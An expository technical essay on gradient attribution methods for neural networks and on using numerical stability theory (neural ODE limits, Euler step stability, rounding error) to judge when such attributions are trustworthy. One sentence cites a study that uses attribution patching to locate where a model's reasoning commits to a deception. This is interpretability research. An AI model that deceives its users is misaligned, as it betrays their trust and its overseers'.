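# Numerical stability theory as a test of when gradient attributions can be trusted

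## Gradient attributions and the ways they can go wrong

A neural network is a function made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Given an image or a stretch of text, it outputs a score, such as the evidence that a photograph shows a dog or the preference for one next word over another. An attribution is a number for how much an input feature (a pixel, a word) or an internal component contributed to that output. A gradient attribution gets this number from a derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every feature at once, and the method is popular largely because it takes so little compute. On *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 fine-tuned models, gradient attribution was the only class of interpretability method that consistently improved predictions of what a model would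 do.

Researchers have long complained that the gradients of deep networks are noisy. A similar problem arises when computing an orbit or a weather forecast step by step, because a small error at one step can grow over the next thousand. Numerical analysts have developed tests for when this happens. Many deep networks resemble these step-by-step calculations, so the same tests might apply to their gradients.

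### The attribution methods

Write $F(x)$ for the network's score on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The plainest attribution is the gradient itself,

$$R_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

and its usual form is a heat map over an image, showing the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature,

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

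which at first served to make such heat maps sharper. The two answer different questions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, take a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient puts the second investment far ahead, because an extra unit there earns more. If nearly all the money went into the first, gradient times input puts that one ahead, because it supplied most of the total.

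A derivative describes the function only at one point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages it along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, for example) to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

These attributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, which makes the method attractive when the size of the score matters and the user wants all of it accounted for, as with an insurance premium. The method requires between 20 and 300 gradient computations instead of one.

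Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backward, layer by layer, by a fixed rule. Under the common $\epsilon$-rule, unit $i$ receives from each unit $j$ above it a share proportional to what it sent up:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i + b_j .$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. LRP is fast enough to explain every example in a large dataset. In a benchmark in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), it produced 204 explanations a second for the image classifier VGG-16, while integrated gradients produced 5.8. Ancona and colleagues proved that the $\epsilon$-rule is equivalent to gradient times input, except that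 the backward pass uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ instead of the slope $f'(z)$ of each unit's nonlinear function $f$.

### Activation patching as the reference

All these scores are estimates or conventions, so one needs a measurement to hold them against. For image classifiers, Samek and colleagues describe pixel-flipping, in which the tester removes pixels in order of their attributed relevance and watches how fast the class score falls. For the inside of a language model the usual reference is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also list as causal tracing and interchange intervention. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In a corrupted copy Mary gives the bag, and the answer becomes "John". The researcher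 runs the model on the corrupted copy but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head (a unit that moves information between words), with its value from the original prompt. The later layers then recompute, and the researcher records how far the score for "Mary" over "John" has moved. If $a$ is the old activation, $a + \delta$ the new one and $M$ the score, the measured effect is

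$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it agrees with an effect measured in this way, by actually changing the thing in question.

The trouble is the cost, because every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate,

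$$\hat\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla_a M(a),$$

and obtains it for every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers use it to narrow a search. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), for instance, it ranks the attention heads behind the sentence at which a model's reasoning commits to a deception.

Activation patching is a somewhat imprecise reference for checking gradient attributions. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants and little consensus on which to use. Nanda copies activations from the good run into the corrupted one, which tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer. Kramár and colleagues copy in the other direction, which tests whether the answer suffers without the component. An attribution might agree with one measurement but not the other, so a claim of faithfulness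 should specify which replacement it refers to.

### The backward pass

Each method above except activation patching itself relies on the same backward computation, or on a modified version of it. Let the network apply layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$ in turn, and let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule the gradient of a single output score is

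$$\nabla F = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_L^\top .$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from the right, starting at the output and multiplying by one transposed Jacobian at a time until it reaches the input.

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs and two hidden units, with $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Each hidden unit applies the function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and the output is $F = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. At the input $(2, 1)$ the hidden values are 1 and 3, both positive, so $F = 5$. The backward pass gives

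$$\nabla F = J_1^\top J_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and gradient times input is $(6, -1)$, which adds up to the output of 5. LRP (with $\epsilon$ negligibly small) arrives at the same place by sharing. The output splits into 2 for the hidden unit $z_1$ and 3 for $z_2$. The unit $z_1$ took $+2$ and $-1$ from the inputs, so it passes back $4$ and $-2$; $z_2$ took 2 and 1 and passes back 2 and 1. The totals are again $6$ and $-1$, as they must be, since for ReLU the ratio $f(z)/z$ equals the slope.

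The Jacobians depend on the activations, which depend on the input, so any disturbance in the forward pass can alter the matrices in the backward product. Because these matrices are multiplied together, layers that each amplify the signal slightly can together amplify it greatly.

In a residual network each layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + h f(x_l).$$

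*Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2019) scales each residual update by a factor $h$, which is 1 in ordinary residual networks. The resulting formula is the same as Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation $dx/dt = f(x)$, with depth in place of time. The equation gives the direction and speed of motion at every point, and Euler's method follows it by repeatedly moving from the current point $x$ to $x + h f(x)$, where $h$ is a short time step. In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the gradient by $(I + h J_f)^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) describes the continuous counterpart of this pass as a second differential equation, solved from the output back to the input. How much the resemblance means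 depends on whether a trained network's updates are small and smooth enough.

### Four faults behind the word "noisy"

A tiny change of input can greatly change an attribution. In the worked network, $z_1$ switches off as soon as $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. The gradient is $(3, -1)$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ and $(1, 1)$ at $(1, 1.01)$. The output is 2.01 at both points, yet the second feature goes from counting against it to counting for it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) trace much of the trouble to such switches, since a small change of input can abruptly remove or restore a whole component of the explanation. Samek and colleagues show the effect in VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, where the gradient changes much faster than the prediction. In the extreme case, called the shattered gradient, gradients at neighbouring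 inputs are almost uncorrelated.

The numerical tools for this fault are step-size stability and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the average growth rate per layer of the small change that grows most. They fit imperfectly because they track changes in the network's state, whereas the fault is a change in its gradient. For example, a purely linear network could multiply every small change by a thousand and still have the same gradient everywhere.

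A gradient can also be correct, and even steady, but accurate only for infinitesimal changes. If $x_1$ is changed from 2 to 0 in the worked network, the gradient predicts a fall of $3 \times 2 = 6$, but the true fall is 4 because $z_1$ switches off halfway down and the slope drops from 3 to 1. Attribution patching is open to this kind of error at every component. Nanda reports that it works decently for small activations, such as a head's output, and badly for large ones, such as the residual stream (the running sum that all the layers add to). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in one of its two robot-control models ($r = 0.089$).

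Numerical analysts call an error of this kind truncation error, and Taylor's theorem supplies its leading term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the gradient changes. This presupposes a smooth function. In the worked network the Hessian is zero everywhere except at the switches, where it does not exist, so the formula would have missed the error of 2 altogether.

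Rounding can also make gradients wrong. Much work on large models uses bf16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent anything between 1 and about 1.008. For the input $(1.001, 1)$, the worked network's exact gradient is $(3, -1)$. In bf16 both inputs become 1, so $z_1$ becomes 0. Software conventionally takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, so the computed gradient is $(1, 1)$. Rounding can change the outputs of real models too. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), switching between two mathematically equivalent implementations of attention changed the model's top choice of next token on 8.0% of prompts in bf16 and on none in the 32-bit format fp32.

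In the standard model of rounding analysis, every operation returns the exact result times $1 + \eta$, where $|\eta|$ is no larger than the precision of the number format. The analyst follows these small factors through the network. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) applies this model to language-model layers.

This fault and sensitivity to the input can be hard to tell apart. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) compared bf16 and fp32 gradients in Google's Gemma-4 on prompts containing CT images. In the upper half of the 12-billion-parameter model, the gradients pointed the same way, with a median cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, but in the lowest third they were almost at right angles (0.02 and 0.01). An fp32 backward pass over the bf16 activations reproduced the bf16 gradient, so rounding in the backward pass did not cause the disagreement. The activations themselves differed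 by roughly 1%, and relative noise of one part in ten thousand was enough to spoil the fp32 gradient in 7 of 10 measurements. The arithmetic therefore introduced a small error, which the network's sensitivity amplified. Lee was studying training, not attribution, but the disagreement also appeared in the gradients with respect to activations, which attribution patching multiplies by $\delta$.

An attribution can be stable and still unfaithful. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and it remains zero at nearby inputs and in any number format, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The second derivative is also zero there, so a local curvature check would not detect the problem. Two methods can also disagree sharply without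 either being noisy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices such as the baseline or the path, which change the question being asked.

Patching can identify unfaithful attributions, and a few measurements may be enough to help considerably. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a small sample of exact measurements to correct the estimates they did not check. A numerical check would have to work without that sample. Zhang and Wang's reliability score attempts this by comparing the Hessian term with the gradient estimate before any patching. On the small language model Pythia-410M, it ranked a badly wrong estimate (off by more than half) above an acceptable one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is well short of a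 guarantee, and it concerns only the error over a finite change. Can any quantity computed from the model alone, before anyone changes a pixel or an activation, identify which attributions to trust?

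## When a trained network behaves like a discretized differential equation

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a model that computes its output by solving

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), \theta(t)), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

from the input $x(0)$ to the output $x(1)$. Here $f$ is a small neural network and $\theta(t)$ holds its weights at time $t$. Chen and colleagues trained such models directly, with a numerical solver in place of a stack of layers. If the solver is Euler's method with $L$ steps, the model is a residual network with $L$ layers, step size $h = 1/L$ and weights $\theta_l = \theta(l/L)$ in layer $l$.

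Going from a network to an equation is harder. We can always draw a curve $\theta(t)$ through a network's layer weights and write down an ODE, but the ODE is informative only if its exact solution stays close to the layers' activations.

### Small updates and smooth weights

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bounded the distance between the two. Suppose $f$ is Lipschitz in $x$ with constant $K$, meaning that moving $x$ by some distance changes $f$ by at most $K$ times that distance. Let $C$ be the largest acceleration that the equation produces. An Euler step moves in a straight line for a time $1/L$, so it misses the curved solution by at most $C/(2L^2)$. Each later layer can enlarge an existing miss by a factor of at most $1 + K/L$. Summing over the layers gives

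$$\| x_l - x(l/L) \| \;\le\; \frac{e^K - 1}{2K} \cdot \frac{C}{L}.$$

The right-hand side may not vanish as the network gets deeper, because $C$ can also grow with depth. Part of the acceleration comes from the change in the weights over time. If neighbouring layers have unrelated weights, the curve $\theta(t)$ has to move from one value to the next within a time $1/L$. That part of $C$ then grows in proportion to $L$, which cancels the reduction from added depth.

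Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weights alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ and each of the $L$ layers adds $\theta^2/L$, so the whole network adds 1. In the ODE, the weight moves linearly between $+1$ and $-1$, so $\theta^2$ averages $1/3$ and the total is only $1/3$. This gap of $2/3$ remains however deep the network is. If one interpolates the updates instead of the weights, the ODE gives exactly 1, so the result also depends on how one interpolates between layers.

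A residual network with $L$ layers converges to a neural ODE as $L$ grows if each update is scaled by $1/L$, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most a constant divided by $L$, the weights stay bounded, and the update function $f$ is Lipschitz. Under these conditions, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022) proved in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* that the gap between the network and the ODE is at most a constant divided by $L$ at every layer.

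Neighbouring layers are normally unrelated at the start of training, because each layer's weights are drawn independently at random. Independent updates with mean zero partly cancel, so the sum of $L$ of them grows only like $\sqrt{L}$, whereas the sum of $L$ similar updates grows like $L$. The two cases therefore need different scaling factors. For independent weights and a factor $L^{-\beta}$, the 2022 analysis found that the output explodes with depth if $\beta$ is below $1/2$, and that the network ends up returning its input unchanged if $\beta$ is above $1/2$. Only $1/\sqrt{L}$ gives a useful network in the limit. With that factor, the expected squared change from input to output, relative to the squared length of the input, lies between about 0.65 and 1.72 for a deep network. The same bounds hold for the change in the gradient between the last layer and the first.

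The limit in this case is a stochastic differential equation, in which the state is pushed randomly by Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The randomness comes from drawing the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output and gradient. But the path through the layers is jagged at every scale and has no derivative with respect to depth, so an error analysis for smooth solutions does not apply. For the simplest architecture, the expected gap between network and limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{L}$, much more slowly than in the smooth case. In the same paper's experiments with weights of intermediate roughness, the critical exponent rose gradually from $1/2$ to 1 as the weights became smoother.

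### What training does to the weights

Training can change both the size of the weights and their smoothness. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks of many depths and measured how the weights changed as depth increased. Their fully connected networks had up to 10,321 layers on a synthetic task and up to 942 on a reduced version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Each layer computed

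$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \delta\, \sigma(A_l x_l + b_l),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training set the values of $\delta$, $A_l$ and $b_l$. A neural ODE limit would require $\delta$ to shrink like $1/L$ while the weights $A_l$ approached a smooth curve of constant size.

When $\sigma$ was tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the trained weights did vary smoothly from layer to layer, although the training objective contained no term to encourage it. However, $\delta$ shrank only like $L^{-0.7}$, and the weights $A_l$ shrank too, like $L^{-0.2}$ or $L^{-0.3}$ depending on the dataset. Together these still come to roughly $1/L$, so there is an ODE limit, but it is

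$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \bar A(t)\, x + \bar b(t).$$

The nonlinear function drops out in the limit because its argument tends to zero, where tanh is almost linear. The gradient would then be the same at every input, and gradient attributions would be perfectly steady. But the network approaches this limit slowly, because $L^{-0.3}$ is still 0.31 at 50 layers and 0.06 at 10,321.

With ReLU, the weights instead consisted of a smooth trend plus a jagged part that behaved like the steps of a random walk. Removing the jagged part raised the training loss about tenfold, so the network depended on it. Cohen and colleagues associate this case with a stochastic limit, although their theorem covers only smooth activation functions.

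Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, fitted neither description. Cohen and colleagues trained them with 8 to 121 residual layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. (ResNet-152 has 50 residual layers by the same count.) The largest weights did not shrink as networks got deeper, which suggests that a limited number of weights stay large at any depth. These networks had no batch normalization, a rescaling of activations common in image classifiers, so the result should be applied to standard models with some caution.

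The exponents also depend on how the network is trained. Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks*, varied the learning rate and batch size for the tanh networks. The exponent for $\delta$ ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending mostly on the learning rate, while the two exponents still added up to about 1.

A network that starts as a discretized ODE can still resemble one after training. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*, proved this for networks with the factor $1/L$, a smooth activation function and initial weights that are the same in every layer or vary smoothly. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, with gradients clipped to keep them bounded. After any finite training time, the weights of neighbouring layers still differ by at most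 a constant divided by $L$, and the network converges to a neural ODE as the depth $L$ grows. The constant in the proof grows exponentially with training time, but in a synthetic experiment the actual differences grew much more slowly. For unlimited training time, the theorem also requires small target values, sufficient depth, and layers whose width is at least proportional to the number of training examples.

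The same researchers then trained convolutional networks with the factor $1/L$ on CIFAR-10. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth approximation to it, and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth.

| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | same in every layer | 79.9% | yes |
| GELU | independent | 85.7% | no |
| ReLU | same in every layer | 88.1% | no |
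| ReLU | independent | 88.4% | no |

The one network here with an ODE structure was also the least accurate. Standard image classifiers resemble the bottom row and usually also lack the factor $1/L$. When Sander and colleagues added the factor alone to ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer classifier, its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs was 77.9%, compared with 77.8% without it. But training can offset a constant factor by enlarging the weights, so similar accuracy does not show that the updates became small.

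### Whether the gradients converge too

For attributions, the network's gradient must approach that of the ODE, as well as its output. Adding the ripple $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its derivative by up to 10. Two models can therefore agree closely on every prediction and have very different gradients.

Cont and colleagues closed this gap for smooth activation functions by deriving the limits of backpropagation itself. Let $G(t)$ be the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the state at depth $t$. When the forward pass converges to a neural ODE, the product of layer Jacobians converges to the solution of

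$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -\,G(t)\, J_f(x(t), \theta(t)), \qquad G(1) = I,$$

where $J_f$ is again the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state. This is the backward equation that Chen and colleagues use for neural ODEs, so here the gradient of the network really does approach the gradient of the ODE. When the forward limit is the linear equation of the tanh experiments, $J_f$ becomes $\bar A(t)$, and the input no longer appears.

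In the stochastic case, the chain rule gives $G(t) = D(1)\,D(t)^{-1}$, where $D(t)$ is the Jacobian of the state at depth $t$ with respect to the input. Cont and colleagues proved that the network's gradients converge to this expression, with $D$ solving a stochastic equation that runs forward from the input. At any depth, $G$ depends on the weights of all the layers, including earlier ones, because the earlier weights determine the activations at which the later Jacobians are evaluated. $G$ therefore does not satisfy a self-contained stochastic equation running back from the output, contrary to what earlier work on neural stochastic differential equations had proposed.

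These are statements about infinite depth. Sander and colleagues tested the backward correspondence at ordinary depth, using a shortcut that ODEs allow. Backpropagation normally has to store the activations of every layer. With an ODE one can discard them and recover them during the backward pass by running the equation in reverse, which for a residual network means

$$\tilde x_l = \tilde x_{l+1} - \frac{1}{L} f(\tilde x_{l+1}, \theta_l).$$

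Training ResNet-101 on ImageNet failed when gradients from this reconstruction were used in just one stage, which has 23 residual blocks. The error bound for the reconstruction depends on the size and Lipschitz constant of the updates, divided by the number of layers, but not on smoothness in depth. The failure therefore suggests that the updates were too large for 23 blocks. The reconstruction worked in a network with 100 blocks per stage. This network was initialized from a trained network that used the same weights throughout each stage, and fine-tuning with the approximate gradients raised its ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%.

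### The solver-swap test

A theorem about infinite depth cannot show whether a particular trained network is close enough to an ODE, but the test that Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2021) used in *ResNet After All* can. If a model represents the solution of an ODE, a solver with equal or smaller numerical error should give practically the same result, with no loss of accuracy. They trained neural ODEs with one solver and tested them with another. Models trained with too coarse a solver lost accuracy sharply under a finer one, while models trained with steps shorter than a critical size stayed accurate. They also proposed an algorithm that monitors the solver during training and adjusts the step size to keep it below the critical size.

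A one-dimensional example shows how a model can depend on its solver. Suppose the task is to reverse the sign of a number, and training finds $f(x) = -2x$ with a single Euler step of length 1. The model computes $x - 2x = -x$, which is correct. With two steps of length $1/2$, it computes 0 instead. The exact solution of $dx/dt = -2x$ at time 1 is about $0.14x$, which has the wrong sign, so the model solves the task only because of its solver's error. The gradient of the exact solution is about $0.14$, while the trained model's is $-1$, so an attribution based on the ODE would also have the wrong sign.

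No ODE in one dimension can compute $-x^2/2$. Two solutions of the same ODE cannot meet, since they would have to be identical from that point on, so the ODE preserves the order of its inputs, which this function does not. Residual networks don't have this restriction. When Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer residual network to compute the function, the paths of different inputs through its layers crossed.

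The test is practical because it uses the network at its actual depth, without retraining or assumptions about how the weights would behave with more layers. It needs only extra forward passes, and it doesn't need labels if the user compares outputs instead of accuracy. For an ordinary residual network, the user must first choose an equation. The simplest choice is to treat each layer's update as its own ODE over one unit of time. The test then replaces the layer's single step with two half-steps.

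A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. A drop in accuracy rules out the chosen ODE as a description of the network. If accuracy holds, individual outputs may still have changed, and gradients can differ even when outputs agree, as the ripple example shows. Someone who wants to use the ODE to judge attributions should therefore also compare the attributions under both solvers. Agreement would not guarantee steady attributions, however, because even an exactly solved ODE can be chaotic.

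### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which are also residual networks. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, made up of attention heads, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. Each sublayer makes its own residual update.

The theory only partly covers transformers. The 2023 theorem of Marion and colleagues extends to a transformer with a Lipschitz form of attention, but standard attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded. Standard transformers also start from independent random weights, which the theorem excludes. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) shows that a single scaled transformer update is consistent with a continuous-depth equation, so the two agree to leading order when the step is short. Consistency is necessary for convergence, but the result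 does not establish whether trained transformers have short steps or smooth weights. One encouraging sign about step size comes from Bachlechner and colleagues, who let transformers learn a scaling factor for each layer and found factors of about $1/L$ at the end of training, according to the 2022 paper by Marion and colleagues.

Recent work has changed the solver inside pretrained language models. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, started from two models of the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They treated each sublayer $F$ as the ODE $dx/dt = F(x)$ over one unit of time, so that the original update $x + F(x)$ is one Euler step. They then replaced that step with Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate $F$ at several intermediate points to follow the curve more accurately. The simplest of these,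 the midpoint method, computes

$$x + F\!\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}F(x)\right).$$

Their main models take two midpoint steps of half the length, which requires four evaluations of each sublayer but adds no parameters.

After 100,000 steps of further training and then fine-tuning on each task, the converted models did better on eight scientific tasks. Mean accuracy rose from 10.06% to 17.83% for the smaller model and from 13.37% to 24.33% for the larger one. A control version of the smaller model, which trained on the same data and applied each sublayer four times in a recurrent loop, reached 12.04%, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

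This is good evidence that one can turn a pretrained transformer into a useful model with a higher-order solver. It is much weaker evidence that the original transformer was already a discretized ODE, because the weights had 100,000 training steps to adapt to the new solver. Ott and colleagues' test does not change the weights. Fan and colleagues do report one measurement without retraining. After converting the model, they multiplied the weights of one layer at a time by a constant, and for most layers the loss was lowest when the constant was near 1. The pretrained weights therefore have about the right scale for the new solver, but the converted model may still compute something different from the original. Because every sublayer has its own equation, even a successful solver swap would not show whether the weights vary smoothly from one layer to the next.

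### Which tools depend on the ODE

Nobody has established that a neural ODE accurately describes standard ReLU classifiers or pretrained language models, and for some convolutional networks the evidence is against it. The consequences differ between numerical tools.

Truncation error in depth is the gap between the layers and the exact solution of the underlying ODE, so it is undefined if no such solution exists. Reconstructing activations in reverse also depends on the ODE, and so does the argument that halving the step should halve the error. Anyone who applies these ideas to a trained network should run a solver swap first.

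The finite-time Lyapunov exponent has no such requirement. It is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{L} \log \sigma_{\max}(J_L \cdots J_1),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the product of layer Jacobians stretches any small change. One can compute it for any differentiable network, with or without residual connections. Gradient correlation needs only the gradients at two inputs, and rounding analysis needs only the operations that the computer carries out. The truncation error of attribution patching is likewise unaffected, because it comes from the size of the change $\delta$ to an activation and has nothing to do with the length of a step in depth.

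Step-size stability depends only partly on the network approximating an ODE. It concerns whether a scheme amplifies errors that the exact equation would not, so its full meaning requires an exact equation. In practice, it leads to a condition on the matrix $I + hJ_f$, which one can check in any residual layer. Without an ODE, the condition still limits how much a layer amplifies a signal, but it no longer distinguishes amplification caused by the step size from amplification the network needs for its task.

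## Step size and the growth of the backward signal

The condition on $I + hJ_f$ comes from the simplest differential equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax,$$

whose exact solution is $x(t) = e^{at}x(0)$. An Euler step adds $h \cdot ax$ to $x$, so each step multiplies $x$ by the same factor:

$$x_{l+1} = (1 + ha)\,x_l, \qquad x_L = (1 + ha)^L x_0 .$$

An error in the starting value also grows or shrinks by this factor, so the numerical solution is stable only if $|1 + ha| \le 1$, which for negative $a$ means $h \le 2/|a|$.

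Suppose $a = -3$. With $h = 1$ the factor is $-2$, so a starting value of 1 grows to 1,024 after ten layers, while the exact solution at that time is about $10^{-13}$. With $h = 0.1$ the factor is 0.7, and ten layers reduce the value to 0.028, reasonably close to the exact 0.050. The value shrinks only if $h$ is below $2/3$. For positive $a$ the factor exceeds 1 at every step size, but the exact solution also grows, so the step size does not cause the growth.

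The backward signal meets the same factors in reverse order. If $a$ varies from layer to layer, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_l} = (1 + ha_{L-1})\,(1 + ha_{L-2}) \cdots (1 + ha_l).$$

With $a = -3$ and $h = 1$ throughout, the gradient is 1 at the output, $-2$ one layer earlier, then 4, then $-8$, and so on up to 1,024 at the input. Attributions would therefore double in size and flip sign with each layer back from the output. In the exact equation, the corresponding sensitivities are all positive and never exceed 1.

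Gradient times activation would hide the sign flips. The activation also changes sign at every layer, so with a starting value of 1, the product is 1,024 at every layer. Whether the instability is visible can therefore depend on the attribution method.

The gradient of 1,024 in this example is still correct, because the network multiplies its input by 1,024. The attribution is wrong only as a description of the differential equation.

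### Eigenvalues and stable architectures

A real layer acts on many numbers at once, and its Jacobian mixes them. Along an eigenvector, however, the matrix $J_f$ only multiplies by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, so an Euler step multiplies by $1 + h\lambda$. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the state rotates as it grows or shrinks. Haber and Ruthotto use this to extend the scalar condition. Their criterion for the differential equation is that the weights change slowly enough with depth and that

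$$\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda_i(J_f) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where Re denotes the real part. For the residual network they require

$$|1 + h\lambda_i(J_f)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In the complex plane, every $h\lambda_i$ must lie in the disc of radius 1 centred at $-1$.

Haber and Ruthotto illustrate the criterion with three networks, each made of ten identical tanh layers with step size $h = 0.1$ and acting on points in the plane. When both eigenvalues of the weight matrix were $2$, two inputs that started close together moved in opposite directions. When both were $-2$, all inputs moved toward the origin. This second network is stable, but in a deeper version the differences between inputs would disappear, and so would the gradient. The third network had eigenvalues $\pm i$ and rotated the points, which kept them about as far apart as they started. Haber and Ruthotto therefore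 recommend eigenvalues with real parts close to zero.

Their first design achieves this by replacing each weight matrix $K$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(K - K^\top - \gamma I).$$

Without the last term the matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that its transpose is its negative, and all its eigenvalues are purely imaginary. The exact equation then neither amplifies nor damps. Euler's method still amplifies, because each step follows the tangent to a circle and ends slightly outside it. For an eigenvalue $i\omega$ the factor is

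$$|1 + ih\omega| = \sqrt{1 + h^2\omega^2} > 1 .$$

With $\omega = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, the backward signal in a linear network of this kind grows by about 5% over ten layers and by a factor of about 145 over a thousand.

The small constant $\gamma$ corrects this by making the real parts slightly negative. *Long Range Propagation on Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024) applies the same correction to networks that process changing graphs, and notes that it makes the equation slightly dissipative. An eigenvalue $-g + i\omega$ satisfies the Euler condition only if $2g \ge h(g^2 + \omega^2)$. In the example, $g$ must be at least about 0.05, but a much larger $g$ makes the signal fade with depth.

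The second approach changes the solver. A Hamiltonian-inspired network, named after the energy-conserving equations of mechanics, splits the state into halves $y$ and $z$ that drive each other:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \sigma(Kz + b), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -\sigma(K^\top y + b).$$

The Verlet method updates one half and uses the new value at once to update the other. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks*, worked out why this helps in the linear case

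$$y_{l+1} = y_l + \beta z_l, \qquad z_{l+1} = z_l + \alpha y_{l+1}.$$

Eliminating $z$ and trying a solution of the form $y_l = \xi^l$ gives

$$\xi^2 - (2 + \alpha\beta)\,\xi + 1 = 0 .$$

The two roots multiply to 1. If $\alpha\beta$ lies between $-4$ and 0, they are a complex pair of size 1, so nothing grows or decays. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same sign, one root is larger than 1. For a rotation of frequency $\omega$, $\alpha\beta$ is $-h^2\omega^2$, so the method is stable whenever $h\omega < 2$. Euler's method is unstable for the same rotation at every step size.

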